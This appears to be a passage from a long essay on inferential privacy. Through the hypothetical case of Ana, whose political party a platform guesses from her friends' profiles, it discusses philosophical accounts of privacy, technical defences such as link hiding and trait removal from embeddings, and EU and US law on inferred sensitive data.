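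A short calculation shows how much this differs from the smoking study. Suppose the platform had to guess Ana's party under differential privacy for her friends' labels, with ε at 0.1. Changing one friend's label could multiply the probability that it guessed party A by at most *e*^0.1. Changing six labels, enough to turn eight friends in party A and two in party B into the reverse, could multiply it by at most *e*^0.6, or about 1.8. If the platform treated the two parties alike, it could therefore guess the majority's party at most 65% of the time with an eight-to-two split, which would make a vote among ten friends nearly useless.

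A guess based on Ana's resemblance to thousands of strangers would lose much less, because it depends little on any one stranger. In this respect, the inferences Ana can do least about are most like the smoking study.

Differential privacy wouldn't impose any of this on Ana's platform in practice, since it limits what a data holder releases to others. Dwork and Roth assume a "trusted and trustworthy curator", but the platform is both the curator and the one guessing. Han and Wang examine another gap in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*. Differential privacy doesn't count learning about one record from similar records as a violation, although an accurate inference of this kind can disclose something private. A company can therefore meet the standard in everything it publishes and still help others guess the politics of people who never mentioned them.

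### Ties are information about Ana

The claim that the platform took nothing from Ana is also wrong because it ignores her friendships. Her friends are free to disclose their own politics, but a friendship is a fact about two people, and the platform learned of ten of Ana's friendships without asking her.

Thomas, Grier and Nicol, in *unFriendly* (2010), examined more than 80,000 Facebook profiles and found millions of cases in which one user's page could expose something a friend had hidden. They used the exposed friendships and messages to predict traits such as politics and religion with up to 84% accuracy. The 84% figure means little without a base rate, and for favourite books, films and music they counted a user as a success if any one of up to ten guesses was right. The friendships themselves did not have to be inferred, because they were visible on friends' pages.

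A list of ties can be dangerous even if nobody infers anything from it. In 1956 Alabama sued to stop the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, from working in the state, and demanded the names and addresses of its members there. The NAACP refused to name its ordinary members, and a state court fined it $100,000 for contempt.

In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Alabama could not force the NAACP to hand over its membership list. Justice Harlan, who later wrote the opinion in *Scales*, noted that members whose names had come out before had lost jobs and faced threats and hostility. He reasoned that forced disclosure would make people afraid to join. The list was accurate and membership was lawful, so the danger came entirely from what other people would do with the names.

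The ruling restrains governments, not private platforms, but it gives a reason to treat records of ties as sensitive even before anyone analyses them. Ana is in one way worse off than the members in Alabama. Their organisation held the membership list and could refuse to hand it over, whereas Ana's ties are recorded across ten phones, so no single holder can refuse on her behalf.

Barocas and Levy argue that privacy dependencies based on ties, similarity and difference raise different moral concerns and fall under different areas of law. Ana can object to the platform having her email address and a record of her friendships much as she could object to a leak, but to object to its guess about her political party, she needs an argument about inference.

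### Control and context

One such argument starts from the view that privacy is control over information about oneself. In this tradition, *The right to privacy and the deep self* (Menges, 2024) describes the right to privacy as a right that others not make personal information about us flow unless the flow expresses, and doesn't conflict with, our "deep self". Ana deliberately left the politics box blank. If the platform tells a campaign that she is "probably party A", it passes on information about her politics against her wishes, even if her friends filled in their own profiles honestly.

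The difficulty is that Ana never controlled the evidence. A neighbour who saw party A posters in the windows of all her friends might draw the same conclusion, and few people would say he had violated her rights. Thomson raised a similar problem by imagining a device that sees through walls. Once her neighbour has built it, she can no longer control whether he looks at her, but she thought he would violate her right to privacy only when he pointed it at her house.

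The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, contextual integrity, depends on norms rather than control. In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz summarise it as the view that every society has norms about how information should flow between people and settings, and that a flow diminishes privacy when it breaks them. For example, friends may share secrets with each other but not publish them. The norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and the terms on which it is shared.

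Ana gave her friends her email address so that they could write to her. When a company uses it to work out how she votes, the recipient, the terms and the kind of information have all changed. But the neighbour's conclusion breaks no norm, because people expect neighbours to notice posters.

Contextual integrity can also explain objections to the use of public information. Rumbold and Wilson, in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, discuss Radar, an app that the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched in 2014. The app checked the public tweets of everyone its users followed and alerted the users to signs of distress. The people they followed had posted those tweets freely, so by the Inference Principle the app violated nobody's right to privacy. Many Twitter users still objected, and the charity soon withdrew the app.

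Rumbold and Wilson argue that a person who makes something public doesn't give up her right over what others can infer from it, unless she meant to. Mainz replies that this would make ordinary life absurd. If Tim knew that he couldn't help drawing conclusions from Jones's truck, he would have to look away when Jones drove home and put his fingers in his ears when Jones talked about it. This is a good objection to a duty not to have thoughts, but a much weaker one to a duty on companies not to make such inferences, because nothing compels their engineers to write a program that guesses people's politics.

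A weakness of contextual integrity is that it depends on norms, which change. If everyone comes to expect platforms to guess whatever they can, such guesses may stop breaking any norm. Nissenbaum answers that people can also judge a norm by whether it serves the purposes of its setting. Few people would say that the purpose of exchanging email addresses is to help campaigns find voters, but people may disagree about the purposes of a social platform.

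### When other people's disclosures devalue silence

Ana's friends did speak freely about themselves, but in a 2014 chapter on consent and anonymity, Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum explain why this may not settle the matter. They describe a "tyranny of the minority", in which a few people who volunteer a trait can reveal it for everyone who resembles them, and so in effect decide for the many who don't agree to share it.

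In *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2021) gives the example of American retailers that wanted to identify pregnant customers. They tracked purchases over time and picked out the customers who went on to buy baby products. A program learned the early signs of pregnancy from these customers' earlier purchases, and the retailers could then look for the same signs in everyone else. Sometimes only a tiny fraction of people need to disclose a trait. Gayo-Avello's program for guessing Twitter users' political parties started from about one labelled user in 800.

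Economists have described the same problem as a fault in the market for data. Suppose Ana supports party A and would want €1 for each percentage point of certainty the platform gains about this. If the platform had no evidence and put the chance that she supports the party at 50%, she would reveal her support for €50. Once her friends' profiles have raised the estimate to 84%, telling the platform would add only 16 points, so she would do it for €16. She has lost €34 worth of privacy without being paid for it.

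Acemoglu, Makhdoumi, Malekian and colleagues (2022) analyse a market for personal data in *Too Much Data*. In their model, one person's disclosure also reveals information about others, who then have less reason to protect what is left of their privacy. The price of data falls and people share too much. Under some conditions, closing the market would make people better off overall, and competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem.

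If the model is right, people's willingness to sell their data for little is poor evidence that they don't value privacy. Ana might accept €16 only because her friends have already given away most of what she was trying to keep private. The result is theoretical, though, and it depends on friends' data replacing a person's own. Sometimes friends' data makes a person's own more valuable. A platform that knows Ana's friends but can't tell which are close to her may want her data more, because her messages would show which friends' labels to trust.

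### Judging the use instead of the source

Mühlhoff proposes a different standard, predictive privacy. Someone violates a person's predictive privacy by predicting sensitive information about her from many other people's data, without her knowledge or against her will, if the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. This holds even if every step before the decision was lawful and no human ever learns the information. For example, a program would violate Ana's predictive privacy if it showed her higher prices because of her predicted politics, without telling her.

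Mühlhoff locates the main ethical problem in the point where a company turns a statistic into a decision. A campaign that treats Ana as a party A voter because of an 84% score is betting on the more likely possibility. He calls this leap the "prediction gap".

The definition seems to cover Mary's insurer. Her risk of cancer is sensitive information, the estimate comes from other people's data, and it costs her money. Mühlhoff calls the finding about smoking beneficial and says that such cases depend on how people use the knowledge. But he also writes that it is generally wrong to treat people on the basis of predictions, even reasonable ones. A strict reading of this would rule out charging young drivers more for car insurance, which many people accept. His standard is more persuasive for secret predictions about politics or health than as a general rule.

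Mühlhoff calls predictive and differential privacy "antagonists" in *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*. He suspects that industry promotes differential privacy to keep discriminatory business models going. Whatever companies' motives, differential privacy protects the people whose records are in the data, while predictive privacy protects the people the results are applied to. A company could respect both, or breach either one alone.

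The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen focuses even less on the individual in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). She argues that collecting data about people is wrong when it produces unjust social relations by creating or increasing inequality, even if it doesn't damage anyone's ability to shape her own life. On this view, the main concern about Ana's platform is that it can sort millions of people by what their friends disclose without giving any of them a say in how it does so. The same records could also be used for good, such as to show a health service which communities its clinics don't reach.

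Viljoen proposes democratic control over data instead of more rights for each person. This fits inferences, since a guess about Ana doesn't require her permission, and her permission alone doesn't make the guess possible. But a majority could vote to use data in a way that exposes a minority, as Alabama's elected government wanted to do with the NAACP's members. Individual rights still seem necessary in such cases.

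### When the guess is wrong

Suppose the platform infers that Ana supports party A when she supports party B. It still doesn't know her politics, so it might seem not to have invaded her privacy.

Munch, in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, separates having privacy from having a right to it. On the account he works with, a person has privacy about a fact as long as others don't know it or rationally believe it. He imagines Shoshana, who reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs. Linda keeps her privacy, but Shoshana has still violated her right to it. Munch argues that this is because the right to privacy protects people from certain kinds of inquiry, where inquiry means taking steps to find something out. A man who hides a camera in someone's house violates the right even if he never watches the footage.

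By this reasoning, Ana's complaint would be that the platform tried to find out, whether or not it succeeded. But Munch presents inquiry only as a necessary condition, so his account doesn't settle whether counting her friends' public labels is a wrongful inquiry.

Scholars disagree about whether an inference has to be accurate to violate privacy. Mainz finds it strange that producing a false belief about someone could violate their right to privacy. Mühlhoff counts wrong predictions as violations if they have bad effects. Dwork and Roth describe Mr T, who buys bread regularly for years and then almost stops. An analyst might conclude that he has type 2 diabetes, and they write that this conclusion harms him whether or not it is true. But a harm isn't always a violation of privacy, and a false label might be closer to defamation.

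A practical reason not to make a privacy violation depend on accuracy is that the platform couldn't tell which users it had wronged. If it gives 100 users a calibrated score of 84%, it is right about roughly 84 of them and wrong about 16, but it has done the same thing to each. A rule it could follow has to apply before anyone knows whether the guess is right. A wrong guess also puts Ana in an awkward position, since the obvious way to correct it is to tell the platform what she wanted to keep private.

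### May Ana ask her friends to keep quiet?

If a person's friends reveal her traits by disclosing their own, perhaps they should have said less. Munch and Mainz test this idea with an example of identical twins. Peter takes a genetic test, learns that he is predisposed to a heart disease and posts the result on social media. His brother Carl is furious. He took a similar test years earlier and told nobody, because the result would have revealed Peter's condition as well as his own. Each twin can claim a right to privacy, but Peter cannot share his result without revealing Carl's.

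They argue that whatever we think of the twins, the case doesn't generalise. A duty is fair only if the people who have it can find out the facts it depends on, and speakers often can't know what others will infer from a remark, because that depends on what the others already know. In another of their examples, Miles tells a friend that his brother has been behaving oddly, and carefully avoids mentioning health. The friend has read a lot of medical papers and works out what may be wrong. It seems unfair to say that Miles has wronged his brother. Genes are different, because everyone knows that identical twins share them. Even so, as Jotwell points out, consumer genetics platforms ask for permission only from the person who uploads the profile.

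Ana's case falls between the two. Most people know that friends often vote alike, so her friends could foresee that their profiles might reveal something about her. But none of them could easily know how the platform combines their labels. Silence would also be a lot to ask, since they would have to hide their politics to protect hers, and each of them could ask the same of her. It might not even work, because a platform can use data about her friends' friends instead.

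A friend who uploads an address book, by contrast, discloses Ana's own email address and the fact that they know each other. Anyone could foresee this, and a friend who refuses loses only some convenience. David Garcia told Science News Explores that people who share their contacts are "not doing anything wrong", since you gave them your details. He seems right that they aren't to blame, but Ana can still reasonably ask her friends not to do it.

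Mühlhoff goes further and argues that everyone who uses digital services has a duty to ensure that their data don't lead to others being treated badly. Munch and Mainz accept that knowingly feeding a harmful system may be wrong, but deny that it violates anybody's right to privacy. They suggest that such dependencies can be seen as a burden people impose on others, like pollution, and that state regulation is sometimes the best response. One person's restraint would do little for Ana. If one of her eight friends in party A deleted his label, the estimate that treats her friends as independent would fall only from 99.4% to 98.6%.

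## What individuals, engineers and laws can do

Ana's friends can't do much for her by keeping quiet about their politics, so she might try to protect herself. Hiding her friend list would do little, because the platform would still have a record of every connection.

### Cutting ties and adding misleading signals

Ana could also try to cut ties. She never declared any, so she would have to persuade friends to delete her from their address books and hope the platform deleted what they had already uploaded. Suppose this works for five of her eight friends in party A, leaving three friends in party A and two in party B. If the parties are equally popular and friends agree 70% of the time, hiding half of her friends lowers the platform's estimate that she supports party A from 99% to 70%.

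Someone might want to hide only one friendship. Suppose Ana is friends with Marek, a party B organiser, and neither lists the other, but they have six friends in common. Link prediction programs, like those used to suggest friends, rank pairs of people with no recorded tie by how similar their positions in the network are, for example by counting shared friends. Such a program might rank Ana and Marek near the top.

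Waniek, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *How to Hide One's Relationships from Link Prediction Algorithms*, proved that finding the best set of changes to hide ties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. They therefore tested two rules of thumb. One cuts ties to people who know the hidden friend, and the other adds ties so that other pairs rank above the hidden pair as likely links.

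The researchers tried both adding and cutting ties on the phone records of 248,763 people. They picked ten people at random, hid three of each person's ties and allowed five changes. Cutting ties made the hidden ones much harder to find. Adding ties made almost no difference, though it helped in smaller networks. Random changes sometimes made the hidden ties easier to find. Hiding ties was also harder in larger and sparser networks, which puts users of big platforms at a disadvantage.

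To hide her tie to Marek, then, Ana would have to drop some of the six friends they share, and she would need to know who they were. Waniek and colleagues add that this fails if the observer has kept a history of the network, in which case the only remedy is not to create the revealing tie. They measured how well people could hide ties, not traits, so their results don't show how much cutting five ties would conceal about a person's politics.

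Adding misleading signals is less painful than losing friends. In the earlier table of likes, a classifier placed Ana on party A's side because her second number was 0.5. If she also liked fishing, that number would fall to 0, exactly on the boundary, and the classifier could not place her on either side. *BlurMe* (Weinsberg, Bhagat and colleagues, 2012) similarly showed that a recommender system could infer users' gender from their film ratings, and that adding a few carefully chosen ratings to each profile made the guesses less accurate with an insignificant effect on the recommendations.

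Decoys can become evidence. If the only people who like both baking and fishing are supporters of party A who want to hide it, that combination points to party A. *AttriGuard* (Jia and Gong, 2018) addresses this by finding, for each possible value of a trait, a small change to the user's data that would make a classifier guess that value. It then picks one of the values at random and makes the matching change. If the odds are the same for every user, the resulting guess reveals nothing about the truth, even to an attacker who knows the method. However, the program finds these changes using its own classifier, and an attacker's classifier may not produce the same wrong guesses.

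Tomas, Ana's brother, has no account, so he has no settings to change, likes to disguise or list of ties to prune. He can ask the six users who have his number not to share their contacts, if he knows who they are. Meta has offered a page where anyone, with or without an account, can ask it to delete a phone number or email address that came from somebody else's contacts. The company keeps a copy of the number on a block list to stop another friend from uploading it again.

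### Removing a trait from an embedding

Engineers can reach data that Ana and Tomas can't. If a platform needs user embeddings to recommend pages but has no good reason to know anyone's politics, its engineers could try to remove information about users' politics from the embeddings.

The simplest method deletes the direction that goes with the trait. In the table of likes, that means setting every user's second number to zero. Eva, who lists party A, and Goran, who lists party B, then have the same vector, (1, 0), so no classifier can distinguish them. The recommender can't either, and it now predicts 0.5 for Eva on all four pages, although she likes only baking and choral music. Real vectors have many more numbers, so deleting one direction usually reduces the recommender's accuracy less than this, but the loss grows with how closely the trait follows people's tastes.

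A more flexible method is adversarial training. While the recommender learns the vectors, a second program, the adversary, learns to guess the trait from them. The engineers adjust the vectors to make this total as small as possible:

recommendation error − λ × the adversary's error

The number λ sets how much recommendation quality engineers give up to reduce the accuracy of the adversary, a model trained to infer the protected trait. Ganhör, Penz and colleagues used this method to hide gender in a recommender system for films and music in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (2022). Gender became much harder to infer, and the recommendations got only slightly worse.

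A trait can remain in a program's vectors after the adversary can no longer detect it. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg trained programs on text until the adversary could guess the writers' demographic traits no better than chance. A new classifier trained on the same vectors still did substantially better than chance.

An invented example shows how a trait can survive in this way. Suppose two numbers in a vector are each either 1 or −1. They always have the same sign for supporters of party A and opposite signs for supporters of party B. Neither number alone carries any information about party, and a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the two, would give everyone a 50% chance. A classifier that multiplies them would be right every time. Some methods, such as LEACE (Belrose and colleagues, 2023), mathematically guarantee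 that no linear classifier can exploit the trait, but this doesn't cover programs that combine the numbers in other ways.

Even a perfect method for removing party from the vectors would have two limits. Engineers need to know the party of many users to apply it, so the platform has to hold the information it is trying not to use. The method also leaves friendships unchanged, so the platform can still count Ana's eight friends in party A.

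### Collecting less and sharing less

Engineers can also reduce the data that reaches the platform. Since 2024, iPhone users have been able to share selected contacts with an app instead of the whole address book. If Ana's ten friends had each picked only the people they wanted to find on the platform, some of them might have left her out. The messaging service Signal compares phone numbers inside a sealed part of its servers, so users can find their contacts without Signal keeping their lists. This suggests that platforms don't need to store the ties of people like Tomas to help users find friends.

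Limits on sharing matter because a network or a set of vectors can be revealing after it leaves the platform, even with names removed. Netflix, for example, published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers without names, and researchers matched some of the subscribers to public profiles on the film site IMDb (Beigi and Liu, 2018, *Privacy in Social Media*). Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee, but Beigi and Liu note that it assumes people's records are independent and that the protection weakens when they aren't. Friends' records, for example, are not independent.

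A data holder can also alter the network before publishing it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Privacy-Preserving Graph Publishing Against Sensitive Link Inference Attacks*, first looked at why hidden friendships are easy to find. Among users of the music service Last.fm, two people with a hidden tie were on average 2.5 steps apart through other people, compared with 5.6 steps for people with no tie. Pairs with a hidden tie also had more similar embeddings.

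The researchers' program alternates between training an imitation attacker to find the hidden ties and adjusting the published network to make that attacker fail, while keeping the network as close as possible to the original. Across six networks, this balanced protection and usefulness better than earlier methods did. As with adversarial training, the protection depends heavily on how closely the imitation attacker resembles a real one. The method protects people only from outsiders, because the platform needs to know every hidden tie to hide it.

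### When European law treats a guess as sensitive

Engineers may have little reason to do any of this unless a law requires it. Under the EU's GDPR, personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, and European courts have read this to include opinions and assessments. If a company stores "84% likely to support party A" with Ana's email address, that prediction is therefore personal data, whether or not it is correct.

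Under Article 9 of the GDPR, a company may not process data revealing political opinions, ethnic origin, religion or trade union membership, or data about health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Another exception covers information that the person has "manifestly made public". This may allow the platform to use the political labels that Ana's friends made public, but it doesn't cover a guess about Ana, who published nothing.

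Three rulings of the Court of Justice of the EU support applying Article 9 to inferences. In Case C-184/20, a Lithuanian ethics commission wanted the head of a publicly funded body to file a declaration of interests, which it would have published online with his partner's name. The court ruled in 2022 that the name could indirectly reveal his sexual orientation and was therefore sensitive. The ruling concerned an inference from a social tie, although a spouse's name reveals far more than a friend's. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court held that data about visits to certain websites and apps could fall under Article 9 even if the information revealed was wrong or Meta was not trying to learn it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even though the customer might have been buying for someone else.

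Together, these rulings leave little room to argue that a guess is too uncertain to count as sensitive data. They also create a serious difficulty, because surnames and postcodes can reveal ethnicity, and almost any list of friends can reveal a trait that Article 9 covers. If the platform processes sensitive data merely by storing Ana's ties, it would need her explicit consent to run an ordinary social network. Regulators haven't gone that far. A sensible rule would apply Article 9 when a company makes or stores the inference, as the Austrian postal company did with party affinities. But that rule is harder to defend because the court said a company's aim doesn't matter.

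### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission came close to proposing a much narrower rule. A leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, would have limited Article 9 to information that "directly reveals" a trait. According to PPC Land's *European Commission proposes major GDPR changes for AI and data processing*, the draft excluded anything derived by comparison, cross-referencing or deduction and required the information to concern "a specific person with certainty". Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that a political opinion inferred from browsing would have lost its protection. Only explicit statements, such as "I support the EPP" (the European People's Party), would have kept it.

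That would have removed almost all of the protection for people who disclose nothing, since a platform infers everything it believes about their politics. And the less sure a company was of its guess about Ana, the freer it would have been to use it.

The privacy group noyb set the leaked text beside the current law in *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025) and warned that the final proposal might differ. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* calls the limit on inferred traits the most controversial proposal in the leak and reports that the Commission deleted it from the final proposal. The chair of the European Data Protection Board, Anu Talus, was "quite relieved", according to Matthew Newman's *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (2025).

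The published proposal still affected inferences in two ways. It added exceptions to Article 9 for developing AI and for verifying identity with biometrics. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that sensitive data could stay in AI systems if removing it would take disproportionate effort, which would weaken protection for inferred traits as well as stated ones. The proposal also made the definition of personal data depend on whether the company holding the data could identify the person. A firm that received user embeddings without names might then have argued that they weren't personal data, even if it used them to sort people by politics.

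On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU announced the member states' position on the Digital Omnibus in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds safeguards for using sensitive data to train AI. Negotiations between the institutions can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position. On 7 December, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that work in Parliament had paused because of divisions inside the EPP, its largest group.

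The confederation wants the package to simplify more. A coalition of civil society groups, unions, academics and companies opposes the changes, arguing in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026) that they would weaken basic rights and make the law less certain. Until the institutions agree, the current Article 9 and the court's broad reading of it remain in force.

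### Banning particular uses

The EU's AI Act also restricts what companies and officials may do with a guess about someone. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. It allows systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. This is close to the principle, in the argument about guilt by association, that blame should rest on something the person did.

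Because of the word "solely", an officer who glances at a score and adds a reason of his own may take the system outside the ban. Chicago's first list would probably have fallen outside it too, because it predicted who would be a victim of homicide and the ban covers predictions about offenders. The Act also excludes military and national security uses, so it wouldn't apply to systems like SKYNET or Lavender.

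The AI Act also bans using biometric data, such as a photograph of someone's face, to infer that person's race, politics, religion, union membership or sexual orientation. The ban doesn't cover inferring the same traits from friendships, which aren't biometric data. A company could therefore face a large fine for guessing Ana's politics from her face, but only other laws would apply if it guessed them from her contacts, even if that guess were more accurate.

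The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to target advertisements by profiling people with GDPR Article 9 data, which seems to include an inferred party affiliation. Since October 2025, a separate regulation has allowed online political advertisers to target people only with data collected from them and with their explicit consent.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter's argument about affinity profiling extends discrimination law to people wrongly grouped with others. She and Brent Mittelstadt also think that data protection law focuses too much on the data companies collect and too little on what they infer from it. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), they point out that people have weaker rights over inferences than over data they supply, and that a right to correct one's data is hard to use against a prediction nobody can verify.

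In "A Right to Reasonable Inferences" (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt propose a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy, damage reputation, or are hard to check but used in important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it and why it needs the inference for its purpose, and state whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the inference.

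In Ana's case, the platform would have to justify using her friends' profiles to decide which advertisements she sees. It would also have to show how often it correctly guesses the politics of people who left the politics box blank, which it can't calculate from its own records. This test is demanding, but it is more useful than asking whether each friend consented to share his own profile.

The proposal is weakest on enforcement. Companies would write their own justifications and would probably claim that their methods were trade secrets. Ana could challenge a guess only if she knew about it. The EU's courts have since moved partway toward the proposal. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. In 2025 it ruled that people may demand an intelligible explanation of how such a decision was made. Both rulings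 concern decisions with serious effects, so they wouldn't help someone whose predicted political party only changes what she sees online.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so protection depends on the state and on who uses the inference. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair practices, and in December 2024 it accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of selling sensitive characteristics, including political activities and religious views, that the company had inferred from people's locations. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people see and dispute reports that lenders, insurers and employers buy about them. The act could cover a score that an outside firm built from friends' debts, but generally not one that a lender calculated itself.

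State laws go further but vary widely. California's privacy act counts inferences used to profile someone as personal information, and in 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people may ask to see them. Colorado's rules generally require consent for inferences about race, religion, health, sexual orientation or citizenship. Washington's health privacy law covers health information that a company infers from ordinary data, such as purchases. Most state laws don't list political opinion as sensitive data, so Ana would have much less protection against a guess about her party in Colorado than in Austria.

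### Collection, inference or use

These measures act at different points, and the right one depends on the harm one wants to prevent. Limits on collection work best against harms that need no inference, such as those the NAACP's members in Alabama feared. They are also the only measures that do much for Tomas, whose file wouldn't exist if nobody could upload his number. They do less against guesses based on resemblance, which rely mainly on strangers' data.

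Limits on inference address Ana's actual complaint, that the platform worked out something she had kept to herself. They are hard to enforce because a platform never has to record a label such as "party A". An embedding can sort users by politics without one, and an inspector could discover this only by training a classifier on the vectors of people whose politics are known. A ban would also stop some inferences that help people, such as the guesses about race that Meta uses to check whether housing advertisements reach everyone.

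Outsiders can test limits on use more easily, as researchers did when they bought advertisements to see who received them. Such limits can also allow an inference for one purpose and forbid it for another. But the file still exists, so a new owner, a thief or a government with different rules could use it, and an officer who has seen a score can't easily forget it.

The EU's regulation on political advertising combines the approaches. It prevents a campaign from using the labels of Ana's friends to aim an online advertisement at her, even if the guess about her is right. Her platform can still hold data on who her friends are, and the campaign can still send a leaflet to every address in her town.
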